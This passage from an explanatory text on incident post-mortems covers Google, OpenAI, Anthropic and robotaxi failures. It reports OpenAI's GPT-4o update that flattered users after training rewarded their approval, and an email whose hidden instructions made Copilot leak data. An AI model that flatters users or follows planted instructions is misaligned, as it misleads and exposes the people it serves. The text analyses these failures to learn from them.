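Google's later chapter includes a deliberately bad post-mortem for comparison. The post-mortem has four owners, and its actions include "make humans less error-prone" and others, such as "improve", that nobody could verify. It was published four months after the incident, which had recurred by then.

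The real incident behind that example began when Google retired a rack of servers. A program erased the disks, but a later step failed, so engineers ran the process again. The list of machines to erase was now empty, which the software treated as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide, and reinstalling the machines took two days. Three years later, a similar incident did far less damage, which Google attributes to the actions from the first post-mortem. This is one case, reported by the company itself, but few published post-mortems have such a follow-up.

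### Blame and responsibility

A blameless post-mortem describes what people did without accusing them. At Google, the people who write post-mortems assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.

The reason for not punishing engineers after an incident is mainly practical. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post about the online marketplace, argues that engineers who expect punishment leave out the details that would explain a failure. Managers then know less about how people work, hidden weaknesses remain, and more errors follow. The post contrasts a "first story", which gives human error as the cause, with a "second story", which explains why the action made sense to the person at the time.

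In the first story about the invoice company, the head of payments was careless. In the second, the bot kept stopping on genuine payments, suppliers complained, and the head of payments could raise the limit without anyone else's approval. A new head of payments would face the same pressure at the end of the next quarter, so the action list spreads those payments out. Teams can also settle for a first story about a model, such as "the model made a mistake", which explains very little because everyone knew from the start that the model would make some mistakes.

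A common objection to attributing every failure to "the system" is that no one is then responsible. Parker and Davies (2020) make this argument about Britain's National Health Service in *No Blame No Gain?*, and they distinguish responsibility from blame. People are responsible for an error if they could have foreseen the result and had enough control over what they did. Blaming them also means judging that the error reveals a serious flaw in their character or motives. Foresight and control come in degrees, so a senior doctor can be more responsible than a junior one for the same decision.

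By this standard, the head of payments bears some responsibility, because anyone in that job could foresee that a higher limit would allow larger losses. The purchasing staff bear little or none if nobody had told them that the bot's check relied on typed amounts. The company can ask the head of payments to explain the decision and help repair the process, without punishing anyone. Kitchen Soap likewise calls for engineers to help prevent a repeat of their own mistakes.

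*Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* found that staff in British services could still feel blamed when investigations focused on systems. According to *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, many in healthcare now favour a "just culture", in which both individuals and organisations are accountable. A clerk who switched off the alarm to avoid paperwork would then be held more accountable than one who misunderstood it.

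### Hindsight and the search for a root cause

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, after it has happened, as more predictable than it was. Raising the limit looks reckless after the overpayments, but in June the risk register showed that the purchase-order check had stopped all 150 doctored invoices, so a second safeguard may have seemed less important.

Kitchen Soap describes hindsight bias as something people can resist but never fully escape. An investigator can start by writing down what each person could see at each point, before considering what they should have done. Counting similar warnings that came to nothing also helps. If clerks had queried 40 unusual amounts since launch and the first 39 turned out to be correct, a manager who didn't hurry over the fortieth was not obviously negligent.

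People also disagree about whether an incident has a single root cause. Google's definition of a post-mortem allows for several, and the disk erasures required both a bug and weak limits on how fast the program could act. Williams and Yampolskiy prefer to study the properties of a system that make accidents likely. They draw on Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, in which accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and quickly affect one another. High reliability theorists point out that some organisations use redundancy, training and vigilance to run such systems for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a way to reconcile the two theories, in which practical drift slowly erodes good practices.

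An investigator can always trace the causes of an incident further back, so where to stop is partly a choice. The reader failed because its training data lacked the new layout, the data lacked it because nobody collected new layouts, and nobody collected them because no one had that job. It seems more useful to ask which change would prevent the most future harm than to keep looking for earlier causes. For the invoice company, that change is probably keeping the reader away from purchase orders, since this protects the check against every kind of misread amount. Requiring root cause analysis doesn't guarantee improvement. *False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice* lists mandatory root cause analysis among several simple remedies that fell short of expectations in healthcare.

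### Investigating an AI agent

An AI agent can fail for reasons that a scripted robot cannot. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort these reasons into three groups.

System factors are present wherever people use the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools). Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled its inputs. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly. The label "cognitive" refers to visible behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

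Suppose the invoice company replaces its bot with an agent, and the agent sends a payment to a fraudster's account after reading an email about "new bank details". The investigators might consider three explanations:

| Group | Possible cause | Record that would show it | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | The scaffolding removed the sender's address before the model read the email | Inputs and outputs of the scaffolding | Correct the code |
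| Contextual factor | The tool that looks up known accounts was unavailable | The tool's error log | Hold payments while the tool is down |
| Cognitive error | The agent saw both account numbers and assumed that the newer one was right | The model's inputs, written reasoning and actions | Require a clerk to confirm every new account |

An incident may have more than one explanation, since system and contextual factors often lead to cognitive errors. The boundaries between types of cause can also be unclear, so the researchers advise putting each cause under the type that best helps to find a remedy.

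Public reports rarely include enough detail for this kind of analysis. When an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data in a demonstration, outsiders could not tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or identified them as outside text and followed them anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

Even complete logs may not explain an incident, because an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the exact model version and settings, so that investigators can recreate the incident. The invoice company could rerun the agent on the fraudulent email 100 times with the lookup tool working. If the agent still chose the wrong account 30 times, the broken tool would not fully explain the error.

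### OpenAI's overly flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

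OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because the trial users liked it.

The training signal and the trial probably shared a weakness, because both relied partly on what users liked. A model that learned to please users would do well in a trial that measured whether they were pleased. The invoice company's purchase-order check failed in a similar way when both amounts came from the same reader.

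OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days were enough to expose many people to the problem.

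OpenAI now calls the release the wrong decision. The testers' unease looks like a clear warning, perhaps partly because we know the outcome. The post-mortem does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when metrics look good, to test for sycophancy before release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned fuller release notes, which an outsider could check, and an optional early trial for some updates. Another item on the list, "Improve our offline evals", is vague in the way Google warns against, although the company may have a more specific version internally.

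### Anthropic's three faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's model Claude worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all of them to the software that runs the model:

| Fault | Began | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Corrected routing from 4 September |
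| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and some code contained obvious errors | Reversed the change on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Reversed the change on 4 and 12 September, then adopted an exact method |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used the programming tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

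Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic made the first repair to the routing 30 days after the error began, and its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

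The compiler bug shows how a team can be wrong about a root cause. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words. This bug appeared intermittently, depending on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were on.

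Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also developed more sensitive tests, added checks for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Seven months later, Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March and April 2026, the company had reduced how long Claude reasoned by default, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning, and made its code worse by telling it to write shorter answers. Users again reported the problem before the company's tests could reproduce it, partly because unrelated internal experiments hid the deletion bug from staff. In response, Anthropic promised that more staff would use the public version.

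None of the three 2025 faults had returned, which is some evidence that the repairs worked. But Anthropic had not met its broader aim of catching a decline before users did, at least for Claude Code. Post-mortems may also build less trust than companies hope. Fortune (2026) quoted one user who appreciated the second post-mortem but did not believe that Anthropic had fixed everything.

### Has the fix worked?

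If a failure does not return after a fix, the team may have solved the problem or may just have been lucky. Suppose each exposure, such as one processed invoice, has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* exposures is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If each exposure independently has probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* exposures falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* exposures without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

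Suppose a failure used to happen once in 10,000 invoices. To show that the rate has at least halved, the team needs an upper limit of one in 20,000 on the new rate. That takes 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 invoices without a failure, which the bot processes in 30 working days.

| Invoices without a failure | Chance of this if the fix did nothing | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 3,300 |
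| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 300,000 | Practically 0 | 1 in 100,000 |

This assumes that the team knows the old rate. If "once in 10,000" means that the team saw one failure in its first 10,000 invoices, the true rate could plausibly have been from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. In that case, 60,000 clean invoices still show that the new rate is below one in 20,000, but not that the rate has halved.

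If one failure occurs during the test, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/*n*, and the team would need about 95,000 invoices. The team should choose the number of invoices in advance, because if it plans for 60,000 and extends the test to 95,000 only after seeing a failure, it has about an 8% chance of approving a fix that leaves the failure rate at one in 20,000.

The team also has to notice failures. If it detects only half of them, it needs 120,000 invoices. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, noticing failures matters much more than the number of exposures. Even if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had sent one message a week, 60,000 messages would have arrived in about 73 seconds, but somebody would have had to judge whether each answer was too flattering.

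A change in conditions can make a useless fix look successful. If clerks handle all the invoices in the new layout during the test, the test doesn't include the situation that caused the failure. Even if the bot handles them, they make up only 5% of the total, so 60,000 invoices include just 3,000 in that layout, and the upper limit for the layout is one in 1,000. Similar cases also provide less evidence than independent ones. Thousands of invoices from the same supplier might all be easy to read, just as follow-up messages to Claude tended to reach the same server.

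Failure counts are misleading when the number of chances to fail changes. If the company processes twice as many invoices and the fix halves the failure rate, the number of failures stays the same. For the same reason, evaluating Waymo's remedy for cars passing stopped school buses requires comparing the number of failures with the number of stopped school buses the cars meet. The team should normally restart the count after retraining the invoice reader, because retraining changes the system being tested.

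When the team knows what triggered a failure, it can test the fix much faster by recreating the trigger. Three hundred invoices doctored to use the new layout may reveal more about that fault than 60,000 ordinary ones. The team still needs to test the bot on ordinary invoices, because the doctored ones can't show how often it will fail for other reasons.

### Does reporting incidents reduce harm?

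*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a long history of successful reporting in the aviation, maritime, chemical, nuclear and railway industries. It explains that reporting is based on the ideas that near misses usually precede a serious accident and share its causes, and that the people who were present can describe conditions others would never learn about.

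This history is encouraging, but aircraft, training and procedures improved over the same decades, so it doesn't show how much reporting helped. Researchers are unlikely to get a controlled comparison, because a regulator would have to let some airlines stop reporting.

The record in medicine is less encouraging. American hospitals have used incident reports since 1965, yet a 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals, cited by Seferian and colleagues, found preventable harm in 7% of stays. A 2015 review by Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, found little evidence that reporting identified hazards better than other methods, though it did help improve the processes of care.

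Incidents recur partly because of how hospitals handle incident reports. According to Seferian and colleagues, hospitals typically receive thousands of reports a year, many about similar, lower-risk events, and only 32–65% contain useful information about contributing factors in the workplace. Nurses fear punishment and seldom hear what happened after a report. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed reports included written advice on how to prevent a repeat. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* notes that the same kinds of harm, such as falls and medication errors, recur every year in many countries.

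Seferian and colleagues designed their SAFE Loop to address these problems. Nurses on a ward help choose one kind of medication error, learn to write more informative reports about it, and hear what investigators found and what will change. Pilot tests showed that the method was practical and nurses liked it, but the tests could not show that it made patients safer. In 2025, a trial was under way that randomly assigned 20 nursing units to the method or to usual care.

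Machine learning teams have some advantages over hospitals. They can turn a reported failure into a permanent automated test, and they can send a corrected model to every customer at once, whereas a hospital has to change the habits of hundreds of nurses. If the logs are complete, investigators can also see what a system received and did without relying on anyone's memory.

In other ways, learning from reports is harder. An old report may describe a system that no longer exists, because a model can change within weeks, while an airliner's design may stay much the same for years. A clerk may never notice a misread amount that the bank happens to reject, whereas a pilot usually notices a near miss. Near misses and serious failures may also have different causes. If most of the reader's small errors come from smudges and its tenfold errors come from decimal commas, studying the small errors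 won't prevent the tenfold ones.

The hospital evidence suggests that the invoice company should judge its reporting by how many reports led to a change, how many of those changes passed a test, and whether the people who sent the reports heard back, rather than by the number of reports.

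## What do robotaxi failures show about preparation and response?

Uber, Cruise and Waymo each had a safeguard against the kind of failure they later had, but all three safeguards failed. Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to watch the road, Cruise on software that chose how to stop after a collision, and Waymo partly on remote staff who responded to requests from its cars. The companies differed more in how quickly they restricted their cars afterwards.

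### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

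The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still or along the next lane |
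| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, which it usually predicted would stay still. If it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane. None of these predictions had her crossing the road, though she was walking steadily across it. The software also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path only by classifying her as a pedestrian and tracking her continuously.

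The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

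The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the woman and travelling at 43 miles per hour. It hit her at 39. Removing only the delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 30, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Removing both restrictions, so that the car immediately braked at the software's maximum of 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), would have reduced it to about 17.

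The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency brakes, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre also found, in a test with a motorised dummy, that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

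With these safeguards off, avoiding a crash depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### What Uber could have foreseen

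Investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for not preparing for it. People supervising a machine that rarely fails tend to stop checking it, a problem known as automation complacency, and they get worse at noticing failures as the machine becomes more reliable. The NTSB cites evidence of this from aviation, air traffic control and shipping, and had already found overreliance on automation in two crashes of partly automated cars.

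Uber also had evidence from its own cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed videos from cameras facing its operators and found 18 who had broken its ban on using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But supervisors usually looked at the videos only after somebody reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and make notes on a tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice them using a phone.

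Uber also had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but it had not designed its software to account for them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The operators' training for this hazard included motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

The company's incident records would have given little warning. Its self-driving cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian. A team that looked only at these records might have worried most about rear-end collisions.

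Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or manager responsible solely for the risks of testing. The head of operations also did the work of a safety manager. After the crash, the supervisor who came to the scene never asked for the drug test that company policy required for operators.

Uber stopped all tests on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two operators per car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking system enabled and also set up a separate safety department.

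In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. This shows that Uber corrected the known sequence of errors, but not how the software would handle a different one. Restoring the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking was probably more important, because they could also help with failures nobody had simulated.

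### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against a red light and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an outside review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent.

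Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either. She landed in its lane only 0.8 seconds before the impact. But an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something, and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

The car drove on because its software got the location of the impact wrong. The software located collisions using the last known position of the object it had been tracking. The woman was lying on the road, and the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car rather than in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but because the software registered a side collision, it directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

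The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software treat the position as unacceptable, so the car moved forward to find another. If the software had recognised a frontal collision, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was and the dragging would not have happened.

The manoeuvre ended because the woman's body resisted the car's motion and one wheel turned differently from the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car and stopped it 8.8 seconds after the collision. It had briefly detected her legs, but it never recognised that a person was under the car.

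Pulling over was Cruise's safe state for less serious collisions, which makes sense after a scraped door. After a car hits a pedestrian, it can move safely only if a person or system can confirm that the pedestrian is clear of it. To judge this, Cruise's software relied on the same tracking that had just lost the woman the car hit. The invoice company made a similar mistake when it used the same document reader for the invoice and the purchase order meant to check it.

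It is less clear how much of this Cruise should have foreseen. Few designers would have predicted this exact sequence, which involved another car, a raised leg and a map error. But pedestrians trapped under cars are a familiar result of collisions, and a designer could have asked how the car would detect one before it moved. According to a Cruise blog post that Quinn Emanuel cites, this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so Cruise's driving record provided very little evidence of how its cars behaved after hitting someone.

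### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise had a written plan for its most serious category of incident. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it that night because it required too much manual work, and other evidence seemed to support this. More than 200 people joined or left the online "war room", and nobody took charge of making sure that regulators got the full facts. The next day went like this:

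| Time on 3 October | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The complete video from the car is ready, but nobody receives a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells the war room that the car may have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | Staff discuss the dragging at a crisis meeting of more than 100 people |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive the complete video |
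| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging but leave the public statement as it is |
| 10:30 a.m. | Six employees brief NHTSA without mentioning the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Employees brief California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), again without mentioning it |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers ask whether to ground the fleet until they have a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decide against it |
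| 6:05 p.m. | A crisis meeting hears that senior leaders have decided to disband the war room |

Some information was available even earlier. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Two remote assistants, who monitor the cars from Arizona, later recalled seeing the car move or pull over after the impact. Cruise did not interview them until more than a week after the crash, and Quinn Emanuel couldn't verify their accounts.

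At the briefings, employees planned to play the complete video and let regulators ask questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and the regulators did not ask any. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the car's movement the "biggest issue". City officials who saw the video clearly that afternoon asked about the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency.

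Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the first collision and left out the Nissan. Correcting these reports was reasonable, but well into the afternoon the company kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately, even though more than 100 employees had by then heard that it had not.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in California, and Cruise then took its cars off the road across the country. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 staff. According to Newsday, Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update and later agreed to pay a 1.5-million-dollar penalty for incomplete reports. NHTSA found that two of the reports required under the US crash-reporting order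 omitted the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, and Cruise's omission was one of the DMV's stated reasons for it. The DMV also had a more direct concern: a driverless car had dragged an injured woman, and Cruise had kept similar cars in service. Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had disclosed everything, at least until it fixed the software. The omission made the suspension harder to avoid because regulators could no longer rely on Cruise's account of the risk.

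The sources also conflict on whether Cruise intended to mislead regulators. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish such an intention. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission should carry more weight because Cruise and General Motors had hired Quinn Emanuel, whose lawyers did not interview the regulators and described their findings as subject to change.

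The review mostly recommends ordinary incident planning. It proposes a small crisis team, led by one person, that stays in place until the crisis is over. It also recommends interviewing witnesses early and having both a lawyer and either a safety officer or a senior engineer approve every crash report. At the time of the crash, a paralegal was mainly responsible for these reports, with little supervision from the company's lawyers.

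### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA began to investigate in October, and by early December the school district in Austin had documented 19 such cases. Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that NHTSA thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week.

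Waymo could hardly have overlooked this hazard. Every American learner driver has to know the rule about stopped school buses, and the NTSB gives a stopped school bus as an example of an event that Uber's operators in 2018 could flag on their tablets. The defect was that Waymo's cars could slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past it while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

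Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and announced a recall in December. For a robotaxi company, a safety recall is mainly a formal notice to the regulator that describes a defect and its remedy, and no cars went to a garage for this one. Since Waymo owns its cars, it can update all of them within days and file the notice before or afterwards. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a recall's date when the cars changed or whether the change worked.

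The problem continued. On 12 January 2026, at 7:55 a.m., a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing lights and both stop arms out. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary NTSB findings.

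The assistant was supposed to help the car when its software was uncertain, but here the car would have been safer without an answer. The question's wording may have contributed to the mistake, because a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" would delay a few passengers.

A safer design would ask the two questions separately and keep the car stopped while its cameras detected flashing red lights. It could also require two assistants to agree before the car moved. If each answered wrongly 2% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04% of cases. Their errors might not be independent if both were looking at the same unclear picture.

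Remote staff can also be useful. In the same month, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road between two stopped vehicles. The car had been travelling at 17 miles per hour and stopped almost immediately. The child had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. After Cruise's collision, the software had decided by itself to pull over within two seconds.

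### Did the school bus fix work?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix was adequate. The agency noted that most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quoted Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

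Any violation after the fix shows that the fix was incomplete. Most of the violations came afterwards, but that doesn't show the fix was useless, because the period after it was much longer and people were watching more closely. If the cars passed 10 buses in the three months before a fix and 15 in the 12 months after it, most of the violations would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 60%.

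Waymo's answer is also hard to assess. A citation requires somebody to record the violation and report it, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo didn't say how many stopped buses its cars had met in that time, which we would need to know to apply the 3/n test.

The January case suggests the violations may also have had more than one cause. A change to the driving software would not have corrected the assistant's wrong answer, although both failures would have looked the same from the street, with the car stopping and then driving on. A team that treats every such case as the same defect may keep repairing the wrong part. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the inquiry is meant to identify the causes of the later cases and evaluate the fix.

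### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo responded much faster to a different hazard. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and slowed down but didn't stop. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. Four days later, it began recalling all 3,791 cars with the affected software, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

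These limits contained the problem by making the cars less likely to encounter deep water while the company's engineers worked on the software. The cars still couldn't be trusted to stop for it. A single incident, in which no one was injured, prompted the company to act.

In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in active construction zones. The following week, Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States.

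On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. The other recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but something then blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that defect on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

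Nobody was injured in the closed lanes, but that is only partly reassuring. People work on foot in construction zones, often protected only by cones, and a car that enters one at speed could kill several of them. Each entry was a near miss, or close to one, and a reason to restrict the cars before somebody got hurt.

Floods may be easier to avoid than closed lanes. A company can follow weather warnings and keep its cars away from roads that often flood. But a road crew may close a lane with little notice, and the map may be out of date. If its cars can't reliably detect closed lanes, a company can keep them off freeways, as Waymo eventually did. It then loses some business, and some trips become longer. School buses are harder to avoid because they stop on ordinary streets, but they run at predictable times. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school routes for a few hours each morning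 and afternoon until it had tested its fix.

### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. According to company figures reported by NPR in December 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

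A fair comparison with human drivers has to match the places and conditions where the robotaxis drive, because motorways, city streets, night driving and bad weather all have different risks. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable, and the difference between its cars and human drivers is so large that moderate errors in matching would probably not reverse it. But the results are averages over all of Waymo's driving, so they don't show that the cars are safer in every situation. Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, so comparing death rates would take many more miles.

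The school bus violations hardly affect these figures, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injuries. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse around school buses. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, as five other vehicles did in the January case. But without knowing how often human drivers and robotaxis each encounter a stopped bus, nobody can say which are more likely to pass one.

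Thousands of Waymo's cars run similar software and may make the same mistake, whereas a person who ignores school buses is a danger on only one route. NHTSA's notice on the flooded roads lists the defect as present in an estimated 100% of the recalled cars. But one good update can correct all of them, which is impossible with human drivers.

A good average safety record is a strong argument against grounding a whole robotaxi fleet, since some passengers would then travel with human drivers and more people might be injured. But a company can restrict its cars in a situation they are known to handle badly and keep most of the benefit, so the average is a weak argument against doing that. Cruise's leaders missed this distinction when they cited their cars' overall driving and safety record as a reason not to ground the fleet. They could also have considered a narrower measure, such as requiring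 every car to stay still after any collision until a person had checked around and underneath it.

### Which lessons do the cases share?

All three companies knew, or could easily have known, that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, people end up under cars, and school buses stop. A search of past incidents or a pre-mortem might have added detail, but Uber's operators already encountered jaywalkers and Waymo already had a list of bus violations. For these two companies, the harder task was turning that knowledge into a safeguard that worked.

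The cases also show that a backup needs its own tests, under the conditions in which the main system fails. Uber could have measured how often its operators looked at the road after an hour of uneventful driving. Cruise could have tested its collision software with a dummy lying in front of the car, and Waymo could have shown its remote assistants recordings of school buses and counted the wrong answers. Each test would have been a small burden compared with the consequences of the failure. Under the vehicle safety standards described earlier, a safety case should cover the whole system, so it should include these people and procedures.

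The third common point concerns the time between an incident and a restriction:

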